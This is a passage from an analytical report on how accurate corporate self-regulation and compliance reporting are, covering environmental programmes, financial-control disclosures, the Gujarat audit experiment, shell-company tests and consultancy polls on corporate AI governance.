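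Marquis and Toffel found that more environmentally damaging companies were less selective in what they disclosed, although they might seem to have the most to hide. A company one standard deviation worse on environmental damage scored about 0.10 lower on the disclosure measure, nearly half a standard deviation. Marquis and Toffel attribute this to campaigners watching heavy polluters closely, which puts these companies at greater risk of getting caught. Consistent with this, the difference between heavy and light polluters was larger in countries with more environmental organisations and stronger civil liberties, although neither factor had a clear effect on companies in general. Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange, which exposes them to stricter reporting rules, were also less selective, with an average predicted score of −0.106, compared with −0.051 for other companies.

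Both of those averages are below zero, so by this measure companies on average published a slightly larger share of their damage than of their indicators. The study is therefore better evidence about which firms report selectively than about how common selective reporting is. A company that publishes nothing scores zero, the same as one that publishes everything, but excluding those that published nothing barely changed the results.

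The damage estimates are a bigger weakness. Trucost calculated them largely from a company's revenue in each industry, so a steelmaker that was much cleaner than its rivals could look just as dirty. In industries such as steel and cement, greenhouse gases cause most of the damage, so a company can get a low score by publishing only its greenhouse gas emissions. Marquis and Toffel adjusted for broad industry differences, but heavy polluters may still look more open than they are because of how the score works.

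### What happened to the emissions targets for 2020

Some companies miss or drop targets even when these have a number and a date, which should make them harder to evade. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) traced 1,041 firms whose targets for cutting carbon emissions ended in 2020. They found that 88 firms had missed their targets and that the targets of another 320, or 31%, had disappeared.

One of the targets that disappeared belonged to Finnair, the Finnish national airline. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), Finnair did not mention the target in its financial statements when 2020 arrived. By then it had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

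About 12% of firms failed when those with missing targets are left out, but the rate rises to 39% of the full sample if all the missing targets were failures. Firms also calculate their own emissions, so even the apparent successes are partly self-reported.

Firms that missed their emissions targets faced few consequences. The media covered only three of the 88 failures. Journalists mostly reported outcomes that firms had disclosed themselves, so a firm that missed its target could usually avoid attention by saying nothing. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a post about the study on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports no significant effect on share prices or trading volumes, and no significant negative effect on shareholder proposals, media sentiment or environmental ratings. With only 88 failures, the study could have missed a small penalty.

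Many companies have since adopted net-zero targets due decades from now. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) note that these targets are highly visible but hard to verify in the near term, which makes them attractive to a firm that wants credit without changing anything. They add that even a sincere long-term target might not lead to visible changes in its early years, so a lack of early progress doesn't show that a firm is insincere.

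### ISO 14001 and outside audits

Some voluntary programmes do seem to change what firms do. The most widely used is ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. To be certified, a plant has to review its environmental practices, carry out a plan for managing them, decide who is responsible and set up a way to correct problems. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limit on pollution, but outside auditors normally certify the plant and come back every year. Setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant.

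Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, tested whether certified plants complied better with US clean air rules. They studied 3,709 plants, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001, and measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each plant as out of compliance. Because plants choose whether to join, Potoski and Prakash first modelled that choice, using each plant's size, emissions, inspections and past compliance, and then estimated the effect of certification. They conclude that certification cut the time a plant spent out of compliance by about 25 days a year.

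That estimate depends a good deal on the statistical model. Potoski and Prakash report that certified plants spent 11.4% of the time out of compliance and other plants 12.5%, a difference of only about four days a year. Most of the estimated effect therefore seems to come from the adjustment for which plants chose to join. The adjustment may be right, since plants with middling records were the most likely to join and plants that always complied were among the least likely. Potoski and Prakash also found better compliance records among certified plants when they used several other models.

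In *Covenants with weak swords*, a study of more than 3,000 plants published the same year, they also found that certified plants cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. Later results are mixed. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, studied US makers of transport equipment and concluded that encouraging large firms to adopt the standard might reduce toxic releases. In an earlier draft, they list four studies that found no relationship between adopting ISO 14001 and environmental performance. They suggest that some heavily polluting plants may seek certification to reduce public pressure and inspections, much the same motive that King and Lenox saw in Responsible Care.

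### Which features made a difference

The contrast between ISO 14001 and the early Responsible Care programme suggests that outside audits matter. Plant managers and regulators told Potoski and Prakash that the audits discouraged firms from deliberately neglecting the standard. But the programmes differed in other ways, and researchers judged them partly on different outcomes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the audits.

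The chemical industry provided a better test in 2005, when Responsible Care began requiring every member to obtain certification from an independent auditor. Li and colleagues compared accidents at 1,460 plants inside and outside the programme, before and after the change, and found no significant effect. The published version of the study, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, has a smaller sample and reaches the same conclusion. Li and colleagues suggest that companies were already following the safety rules out of self-interest, which left the auditors little to improve. They think certification is more likely to help where a programme is failing, as Responsible Care had been on pollution. The accident results show only that adding an audit doesn't guarantee a measurable improvement.

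The case for penalties rests largely on the US nuclear industry. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who considered the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could pass its assessments to the government regulator, and did so twice. In one case, the regulator inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. Chemical companies faced nothing similar from their trade association, partly because competition law limits how far such bodies can punish their members. But nuclear operators were also few and competed less with one another, which may have made cooperation easier.

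Outsiders can tell when a company misses a measurable target, but the 2020 emissions targets show that outsiders may not check. Lu told Trellis, a news outlet that covers corporate sustainability, that financial reporting works better because it has agreed accounting standards, legal enforcement, and journalists and analysts who discuss companies' results. Lu suggests building the same arrangements for emissions.

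Pressure from critics seems to help most when they already know where to look. Campaigners could easily identify the heavy polluters in Marquis and Toffel's study, but catching a missed emissions target meant remembering a promise made years earlier and searching for a figure the company might not have published. The association's peer reviews don't appear to have put much pressure on its members either, judging by the campaigners' second round of phone calls.

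### How far the comparison with AI holds

Many AI policies resemble the early Responsible Care codes. They call for a company to appoint people, form committees and carry out reviews, but seldom specify how much harm is acceptable, and the company usually judges its own progress. AI companies also share a reputation, since a serious failure at one could bring stricter regulation for all. These similarities give reason to doubt that signing up to AI principles will, by itself, make a company safer.

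It would be a mistake to apply the figures from these studies to AI, because most AI controls leave no public trace. An outsider with the right instrument can measure what comes out of a chimney, but a bank's customers never hear whether a reviewer sent a credit-scoring model back for more work, or whether anyone reviewed it at all. King and Lenox had data from before Responsible Care began and on firms that never joined, and they still warned that a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries.

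Comparable data on AI mostly don't exist. Very few companies build frontier models, and many of them have published safety frameworks, so there are almost no similar firms without one to serve as a comparison. Thousands of companies deploy AI, which makes comparisons possible in principle, but no public register records how often their systems harm people. Chemical plant accidents are common enough for researchers to compare firms. The estimates for Responsible Care imply roughly four a year for every 100 plants. The disasters that frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent are too rare to compare this way.

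Selective disclosure would also be harder to measure for AI systems. Suppose the bank publishes test results for eight of its ten AI systems and leaves out the credit-scoring model and the tool that ranks job applicants. A reader who knew there were ten systems could calculate that the bank had published results for 80% of them. To calculate a score like Marquis and Toffel's, the reader would also need to know how much harm each system could do, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

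The evidence on AI is in some respects the reverse of the evidence on pollution. Researchers could measure what chemical plants released but knew little about whether staff followed the codes, whereas an examiner at the bank could more easily count completed reviews than measure the harm they prevented. The pollution studies are therefore most useful as a warning about means-ends decoupling, where firms follow a policy to no effect, and less useful for estimating how often firms fail to carry out their policies at all.

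The method used for the 2020 emissions targets is easier to apply to AI policies, because it depends on public promises with deadlines. If a company says it will review all its high-risk systems by the end of 2027, a researcher can save the promise and check in 2028 whether the company kept it, missed it or stopped mentioning it. Promises that companies stopped mentioning should stay in the count, since leaving them out would make companies look more reliable than they are.

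The contrast between accidents and pollution also suggests that firms are likely to neglect AI controls against mistakes that mostly harm other people. A bank loses money when its credit model approves people who can't repay, so it has good reason to check for that mistake. When the model wrongly rejects someone who would have repaid, the bank loses only a little profit and may never discover the error, while the applicant may lose the chance to buy a home. If AI follows the same pattern as the chemical industry, the bank will check for the first mistake more carefully than the second, even if its policy gives them equal weight.

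## How accurate are firms' compliance reports when someone checks?

The factories in the Responsible Care studies reported their own toxic releases, so a careless or dishonest factory could have looked cleaner than it was. In some other fields, researchers have compared what firms reported with evidence the firms did not control, such as a second measurement. Such comparisons let researchers estimate the false-yes rate, which is the percentage of firms lacking a practice who report having it. If ten banks don't review their high-risk AI systems and six of them tell a pollster that they do, the false-yes rate is 60%.

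### Weak controls that companies did not admit

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, requires the managers of a listed company to report every year on whether its controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion. Managers must disclose any "material weakness", a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could get through. Some companies later find that their published accounts were wrong and issue corrected ones, called restatements.

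Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, checked the control reports that companies had filed with accounts they later restated. They included only companies whose errors they could trace to weak controls, so every company in the sample had a weakness at the time and should have disclosed it.

Rice and Weber found that only 32.4% of the companies in their sample with weak internal controls had disclosed the weaknesses. The other 68% or so had told investors that their controls were effective. Most of the auditors also missed or passed over the weaknesses. The share of companies that disclosed a weakness fell over time, so the reports did not become more reliable with practice.

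Some of these false reports were probably honest mistakes, since managers can't disclose a weakness they haven't found. But incentives seem to have mattered too, because companies that needed to raise outside money were less likely to report a weakness. That need gives managers a reason to hide a problem but no obvious reason to be worse at finding one. Larger companies, clients of the biggest audit firms, and companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services were also less likely to report weaknesses. Disclosure was more common at companies that had recently changed their managers or auditor, perhaps because newcomers can blame an old weakness on their predecessors. It was also more common when the auditor had put in more effort.

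Companies that admit a weakness may even fare worse than those that don't. Global Compliance News' *Study disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (2015) describes research by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu on 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134, or 20%, had reported material weaknesses beforehand. According to a summary from the American Accounting Association, these 134 were more likely to face penalties after the restatement than companies that had reported none. The researchers argue that this is because managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it. A manager who suspects a problem therefore has some reason not to look into it.

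The 68% covers only companies whose weak controls led to a restatement, so the share among all companies with weak controls may differ. Suppose 100 companies have weak controls, and 60 of them disclose this promptly and fix the problem before it causes an error. The other 40 restate their accounts, and 13 of those had disclosed the weakness. A researcher who looked only at restatements would find that 13 of 40 companies, or about 32%, had disclosed their weaknesses, compared with 73% of all 100. The sample also leaves out companies whose weaknesses nobody discovered, and including them would lower the share that disclosed.

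### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company normally chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing a customer. Accountants who carry out SOC 2 examinations of technology companies face this risk, as do many of the firms that audit AI hiring tools. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of changing how auditors are chosen and paid.

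They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to have an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send their report to the plant and the regulator.

The rules for auditors were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and each could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke auditors' certificates for false reports. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were presumably making up readings instead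 of taking them.

The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a reformed system and left the others in the old one.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
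| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Unannounced repeat measurements of 20% of readings |

Staff from engineering colleges did the repeat measurements, known as back-checks. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. The colleges did not audit plants of this class, so they had no need to please these plants as customers. Auditors knew that back-checks would happen but not where or when.

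To find out how accurate ordinary audits were, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants in the old system near the end of the second year. Nobody had told the auditors of those plants to expect this, and the results didn't affect their pay or reach the regulator.

The audits were very unreliable. Auditors in the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates (fine particles and droplets in chimney gas), including 73% that were just inside it, at 75% to 100% of the maximum. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

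Across all pollutants, the colleges found 55.7% of readings within the limits. Auditors reported a share 28.8 percentage points higher, so they must have passed at least 65% of the readings that were really too high (28.8 ÷ 44.3). This is close to the 68% for the American companies, but the two figures are not directly comparable because one is a share of pollution readings and the other is a share of companies.

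Under the reformed system, the 29-point gap shrank to about five points. By the same calculation, auditors now passed about 14% of the readings that were too high. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so the change did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the reformed group polluted less than plants in the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

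Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's penalties. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator did so in over 70%. A truthful audit was therefore a serious threat only to the worst polluters. The size of the reduction is uncertain because extremely high readings at a few plants in the old system account for part of it. Capping such readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

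The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors, because the researchers changed the choice of auditor, the payer, the fee and the checks together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could pick a lenient one even when a central fund paid. An auditor could also take the higher fee and keep inventing readings if nobody repeated the measurements.

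The evidence on the individual parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system had been falling from season to season, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the researchers began paying auditors for accuracy. That suggests the bonus had its own effect, although something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also have had their own effect. After the colleges visited plants in the old system, those plants' auditors seem to have realised it could happen again and reported more accurately.

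The reform left some problems unsolved. Between 26% and 36% of plants filed no audit report, depending on the group and the year. The study also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300.

A bank could copy the main features of this reform for its AI reviews. Someone outside the lending department would assign the reviewer, the reviewer's pay would not depend on the findings, and a second reviewer would repeat a random fifth of the reviews. This repetition would be a form of re-performance, the test that auditing standards rank highest. The same questions about who chooses reviewers, how they are paid and whether anyone checks their work apply to the outside assessors to whom some AI developers now give access.

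### Promises to self-police

Repeating measurements at every plant would be expensive, so regulators want to know which companies they can trust to check themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency offers lower penalties to companies that find, report and correct their own violations. A company that accepts the offer also promises to police itself in future.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used records from 1993 to 2003 to examine when industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

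Close surveillance helped while explicit threats did not, possibly because inspections raise the chance that somebody notices a broken promise. A company that makes a promise under threat may mainly want the threat to go away, so it has little reason to keep the promise once the pressure eases.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, examined whether self-policing reduced pollution. On average, facilities that committed to self-policing later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of these facilities. The evidence for both effects came only from facilities with clean records, so regulators seem to have reduced scrutiny of the right facilities.

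Neither study assigned facilities to self-policing at random. Facilities with clean records may have had better managers, who would have improved conduct with or without a formal promise. This matters less to a regulator deciding whom to inspect, because a past record can still predict conduct even if the promise has no effect. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement.

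An AI regulator would find this approach harder to use. The facilities had years of inspection records, while most companies' AI policies are recent and few companies have had their compliance inspected. A bank with no recorded failures may be careful, or it may never have been inspected.

### Undercover customers

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman used fake customers to test one of the main international rules against money laundering, because managers may prepare for an inspection but can't prepare for a customer they believe is real.

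The rule concerns shell companies, which have no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. Criminals use them to hide who owns money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards for combating money laundering, therefore expects corporate service providers, the firms that sell shell companies, to establish who their customers are.

For *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2015) posed as 21 invented consultants from different countries who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They emailed each provider to ask what a company would cost and what identity documents the provider required. They varied the emails at random. Some mentioned the FATF rule or the penalties for breaking it, some offered extra money for confidentiality, and some came from customers whose background suggested corruption or terrorism.

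Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* describes a team that sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 providers in 180 countries. In 48% of replies, the provider failed to ask for proper identification, and in 22% the provider asked for no identity documents. American firms did especially badly. When the customer appeared to pose little risk, they asked for no documents in 92 replies and fully met the standard in only three.

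Many countries did not regulate these providers, so some of the firms that ignored the international standard probably broke no law at home. A provider might also have asked for more documents before completing the sale. About half of the emails to firms outside the United States and about three quarters of those to American firms got no reply, and some of the firms that didn't reply may have been turning away a suspicious customer. The researchers doubt that this was common, because providers openly refused risky customers about as often as safe ones.

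Many providers needed a reason to follow the rule more than a reminder of it. The team's longer report, *Global Shell Games*, shows that telling providers about the rule made them no more likely to obey it, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering extra money made them less likely to obey. Outside the United States, 14.2% of emails that offered extra money led to a demand for full identification, compared with 18.9% of ordinary emails.

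Providers were less likely to offer an anonymous company to customers with an apparent link to terrorism than to ordinary customers. They were also less likely to demand full identification, which Findley and colleagues report as lower compliance. Much of the fall came from providers who stopped replying. Among firms outside the United States that were willing to do business, 48% demanded full identification from these customers, compared with 43% for ordinary ones. The firms that still replied may not be typical, so the 48% isn't good evidence that the risk made providers more careful.

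Providers in tax havens followed the rule much more often than those in rich countries such as the United States. Richer governments had spent years pressing tax havens to tighten their laws, and that pressure seems to have had some effect. Firms in poor countries also sometimes did better than those in rich ones, so the cost of checking a passport is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Stricter rules have not reliably changed behaviour, however. The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with a larger pool of more than 6,000 providers. Governments around the world had introduced tougher requirements in the meantime, but *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports initial results showing no apparent improvement in compliance, which may have fallen.

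The undercover emails tested whether providers followed the rule, but not whether they would have admitted to breaking it. To find out, the team later surveyed the same providers openly, with their consent. Findley, Laney and colleagues (2017), in *External validity in parallel global field and survey experiments on anonymous incorporation*, found that the survey and the undercover test gave different results. They connect the differences to the fact that firms that agree to take part in a survey may be unlike those that don't, and to social desirability bias, which is respondents' tendency to give answers that make them look good.

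This study is a close parallel to a poll on AI governance, because the researchers asked firms about a rule after seeing how they applied it. Researchers could test some AI practices in a similar way. For example, they could apply for a loan, ask for a person to review the automated decision, and see whether anyone does. But an undercover test can't observe most AI controls, because they operate before a system reaches customers.

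### When firms' reports were accurate

In Gujarat, auditors told the truth far more often when they knew that someone might repeat their work. The colleges repeated only a fifth of the readings, so a regulator may not need to check everything if it chooses what to check at random and visits unannounced. The American companies also risked exposure, but through a restatement, after investors had relied on the faulty accounts.

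The check also needs to test what the firm has claimed. A college could measure the same chimney two weeks later and expect a similar result. To repeat an AI review, a second reviewer would need the version of the model that the first reviewer saw, the test data, and the reasons for approving the model. Without these records, the second reviewer could confirm that a form exists but not whether the first reviewer's judgment was sound.

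Rewards and penalties can encourage or discourage honest reporting. The Gujarat bonus went to auditors whose readings matched the back-checks, whether the plant was clean or dirty. The American companies faced nearly the opposite incentive, since those that had admitted a weakness were more likely to face penalties later. If a bank punishes its lending department for reporting a missed AI review but not for hiding one, the department will probably report few of them.

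Some false reports remained even under good conditions. The figures from these studies may not hold for other firms, because each study covers only cases that somebody checked, which may not be typical. The companies Rice and Weber studied had already published faulty accounts. The facilities in the clean-air studies had volunteered to police themselves. In Gujarat, the researchers chose many of the old-system plants for back-checks because those plants' auditors also worked in the reformed system. Findley and colleagues could judge only the providers that answered their emails.

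A sample of companies with faulty accounts probably makes false reports look more common than they are, while a sample of volunteers may make them look rarer. One group of large, audited companies with a legal duty to report had a false-yes rate of about two thirds. A rate that high is therefore possible, but given these biases, it shouldn't be assumed for companies that answer questions about AI.

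## What do consultancy polls on AI governance report?

Accounting firms, consultancies and software companies often ask executives how their companies govern AI and publish the answers as percentages. The main polls of 2025 and 2026 did not compare those answers with anything the companies had done, so nobody knows how often executives said yes when the true answer was no.

### EY's poll of large US companies

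In September 2026 EY, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting firms, published a poll of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy. But 26% said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) in their own systems, and 47% said their company had at some point bypassed governance to meet an AI deployment deadline.

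Only about four of the 202 companies had no policy, and about 53 couldn't detect unauthorised agents. Even if all four were among the 53, nearly a quarter of the sample had a policy but couldn't detect agents that broke it. At those companies, a rule that every agent needs approval depends on staff choosing to ask for it.

The 47% is harder to interpret because sources differ on what it is a share of. Neely gives it as a share of the 91% of companies that were piloting or deploying agents, which would make it about 43% of the whole sample. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, gives it as a share of "AI decision-makers", which suggests everyone who took part. Either way, it is a count of companies and doesn't show how many lapses each one had. The bank with 40 releases would be included in the 47% whether it had rushed one model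 past its reviewers or skipped every review.

The 47% figure is probably more trustworthy than the 98% figure, because executives have little to gain by inventing a lapse. If the 47% is wrong, it is more likely too low, since some respondents will not have heard about a bypass and others will not have wanted to admit one.

Neely also reports that 92% of organisations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. Few other results in these polls concern what a control achieved. The 92% figure would be more informative if it separated minor problems, such as a missing signature, from serious ones, such as a model that should never have been deployed.

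### Three polls from early 2026

In March, EY (2026) published an online poll, conducted by Atomik Research, of 500 leaders at director level or above in US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Respondents reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval or oversight. They probably had to guess, because an executive can look up how many projects the company has approved, but not how many others staff have started without telling anyone.

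In the same poll, half of the respondents said that the people in charge of AI governance or ethics could, on their own authority, halt a high-priority or revenue-generating project that failed the company's safety and ethical rules. Another 42% said that the board or chief executive would have to step in or approve. Asking about this authority gets closer to practice than asking about a document, although it would help to know when anyone last used it.

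For *The AI proof gap* (2026), Grant Thornton, a smaller accounting and advisory firm, polled 950 senior US business leaders in February and March. Of these leaders, 78% "lack strong confidence" that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. The respondents reported that 52% of boards had set expectations for AI governance, and only one in five said their company had a tested plan for responding to an AI failure.

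The sample contains 100 people from each of nine industries and 50 from banking, whatever the size of the industry. In its description of its methods, Grant Thornton does not explain how it found them. Only about a quarter worked in IT, and most of the rest worked in operations or finance. This mix matters because answers varied widely by job. For example, 39% of chief information and technology officers said their workforce was fully ready to adopt AI, compared with 7% of chief operating officers.

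Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report* (2026) is unusual in separating senior people from those closer to the work. Zapier, which sells software for automating tasks across apps, had the research company NewtonX survey 100 leaders and 100 practitioners at companies with at least 1,000 employees in the United States, Canada and Europe. The leaders were directors or above, and the practitioners were managers, team leads and senior technical staff. NewtonX screened out companies that had no AI or only experimental pilots.

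Among practitioners, 75% agreed that their company had clearly documented its expectations for AI governance, but 69% agreed that these expectations were hard to turn into concrete decisions. Practitioners were more likely than leaders to describe a conflict between speed and safety. Of the practitioners, 79% agreed that governance often forces trade-offs between fast delivery and managing risk, while 53% of leaders agreed that their company had to trade speed for safety.

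Zapier also asked what happens when governance slows a project down. Among leaders, 44% said teams wait for approval, while 45% of practitioners said they put exceptions or temporary controls in place. Zapier concludes that leaders think teams are complying, but practitioners see them improvising.

The answers don't fully support that conclusion, because the two groups chose from different lists. Practitioners could not choose "wait for approval", and 19% chose the nearest option, pausing work until it met the requirements. An exception may also be a legitimate part of governance if someone with authority approves it and adds a temporary safeguard. Only 5% of practitioners said that delivery continued with the risk unresolved, and 75% said that AI systems reached production within defined governance processes.

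### How many companies could give every favourable answer?

Pollsters usually publish each answer separately, but a firm that has a policy and ignores it has not solved much. The more useful number is the share of respondents who could give all the favourable answers at once. Separate percentages only set limits on it:

- The highest possible share is the smallest of the favourable percentages.
- The lowest possible share is 100% minus all the unfavourable percentages added together, or zero if that comes out negative.

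Of the 100 practitioners in Zapier's poll, 75 said that expectations were clearly documented, 75 said that systems reached production within defined processes, and 69 called the expectations difficult to apply. At most 31 could therefore have given favourable answers on all three points. It is also possible that none did, because the unfavourable answers (25, 25 and 69) add up to 119, enough to include every practitioner at least once. Yet either of the first two results, read alone, suggests that three quarters of companies are doing well.

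Someone with the individual responses could quickly calculate an exact figure to replace this range. The range is valid only if every percentage covers the same people. Combining EY's three September figures this way would be unsafe because the two accounts of the 47% imply different groups.

### Why the figures on policies disagree

Other polls found far fewer companies with AI governance in place. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy* describes a survey by PEX Network, which covers business transformation. Accounting Today's *For AI governance, execution lags far behind ambition* reports a poll by AuditBoard, which sells governance, risk and compliance software. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* covers Deloitte's poll on AI agents.

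EY has also asked stricter questions. EY (2025) asked executives about each part of its own framework for responsible AI. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes a poll that EY published in December 2026 with Oxford Economics, a research company.

| Poll | Respondents | What they said their organisation had | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
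| EY, September 2026 | 202 decision-makers at large US public companies | A formal AI governance policy | 98% | Neely |
| Zapier, 2026 | 100 practitioners at companies that use AI widely or are rapidly expanding its use | Clearly documented expectations | 75% | Zapier |
| PEX Network | More than 200 professionals | An AI governance policy | 43% | AI, Data & Analytics Network |
| EY, 2025 | 975 executives | Protocols for every part of EY's framework | About a third | EY |
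| AuditBoard | Respondents to a vendor's poll | A fully implemented AI governance programme | 25% | Accounting Today |
| Deloitte, 2026 | 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries | A mature model for governing agents | 21% | GRC Report |
| EY and Oxford Economics, December 2026 | 1,754 business and government leaders | Monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all agents | 6% | EconoTimes |

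Much of the spread comes from differences in what respondents had to claim. A company needs only a document to count towards the 98%, but three working capabilities across most of its agents to count towards the 6%. Both figures could be accurate for the same group of companies.

The 98% and PEX Network's 43% are harder to reconcile, because both polls asked about a policy. PEX Network also let respondents say that they were still implementing a policy, and 25% did. Even if all of them would have said "yes" to a yes-or-no question, PEX Network's figure would have been 68%, which is still 30 percentage points below 98%.

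The choice of companies probably explains much of the remaining difference between the polls. EY polled only very large listed companies, which have lawyers, regulators and shareholders to satisfy. EY (2026) calls the respondents "senior AI executives" in its announcement, and a company with a senior AI executive has very likely written an AI policy. The professionals PEX Network polled may have worked for firms that barely used AI and had little reason to write one. We can't explain the difference more exactly because no two of these polls used the same question and sampled the same kind of company.

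Fewer than half of the companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's collection of public documents described even an AI strategy. This doesn't contradict the 98%, because a company can have a policy without publishing it.

Questions about confidence tend to produce higher figures than questions about specific work. In AuditBoard's poll, 92% of respondents were confident they could see how outside suppliers used AI, but only 67% said their organisation did formal, AI-specific risk assessments of third parties. If everyone answered both questions, at least a quarter of respondents were confident without reporting such assessments. They may have had other ways of finding out, such as questions in a contract, or simply trusted their suppliers.

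Polls also get high figures when they ask about shortcomings. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that 87% of 3,600 decision-makers pointed to a gap in the approval and control of AI. An executive could truthfully report such a gap and also tell EY that the company has a policy.

### How a belief becomes a fact

Grant Thornton's 78% figure became a stronger claim as it was repeated. The figure covers every executive who was less than strongly confident that their company would pass an AI governance audit, so it can include those who thought the company would probably pass as well as those who expected it to fail. Grant Thornton's press release (2026) changed "strong confidence" to "full confidence". *78% of Companies Would Fail an AI Governance Audit* (2026), published on the little-known website Intelligibberish, then turned the figure into a prediction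 and listed the finding as 78% that "can't pass" an audit.

No auditor examined any of the companies. Grant Thornton warns in its press release that the results reflect perceptions and that "audit" is only a concept, with no pass mark. The executives could also have been overconfident, like the managers in Rice and Weber's study who vouched for weak financial controls. Some of the 22% who were strongly confident about AI might well fail an audit.

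A poll's headline figure can depend as much on how the pollster groups the answers as on the answers themselves. Zapier asked leaders how confident they were of having an accurate, real-time view of AI use across their company. It found that 14% were very confident, 45% were moderately confident, and 41% had slight or no confidence. Zapier emphasised the 41%. If it had counted everyone below "very confident", as Grant Thornton did, it could have reported that 86% of leaders lacked strong confidence.

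Sponsors introduce some of the distortion when they describe their own polls. Grant Thornton's report says that companies with fully integrated AI are "10 times more likely to pass" an audit, but its poll measured how confident leaders were of passing. At these companies, 74% of leaders were very confident, compared with 7% at companies still piloting AI. The report also says that fewer than half of boards have set expectations for AI governance or made AI risk a regular part of their oversight, but its own figures are 52% for setting expectations and 54% for regular oversight.

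CIO Dive, a news outlet for technology executives, reported as fact that more than half of department-level AI initiatives lack formal approval or oversight. The figure comes from EY's technology poll, where it was an estimate by the executives polled. The bullet points at the top of EY's press release also omit that detail.

Technology leaders chose between two descriptions of their company, one that prioritized speed while managing risks as the technology evolves and one that prioritized "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment". CIO Dive reported that the 85% who chose the first put time-to-market ahead of AI governance. Leaders of a company that carefully reviews its riskiest systems and releases the rest quickly would also have had to choose the first.

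Headlines can also understate a result. Gonzalez writes that 47% of decision-makers *know* their organisation bypassed its governance processes, but the headline says only that AI leaders *fear* rapid deployment is encouraging staff to do so.

### What the sponsors sell

Grant Thornton sells advice on governance, and EY sells both advice and assurance. EY published its September results in Jackson and McLain (2026), *AI governance has entered its next phase*. McLain leads AI work in EY's technology-risk practice in the Americas and is deputy leader for AI in its assurance practice there. Such firms have an interest in finding a gap, since a worried executive may hire someone to close it. The 98% doesn't necessarily conflict with that interest. A company with no policy might write one itself, but one that can't tell whether its policy works is a natural customer for assurance.

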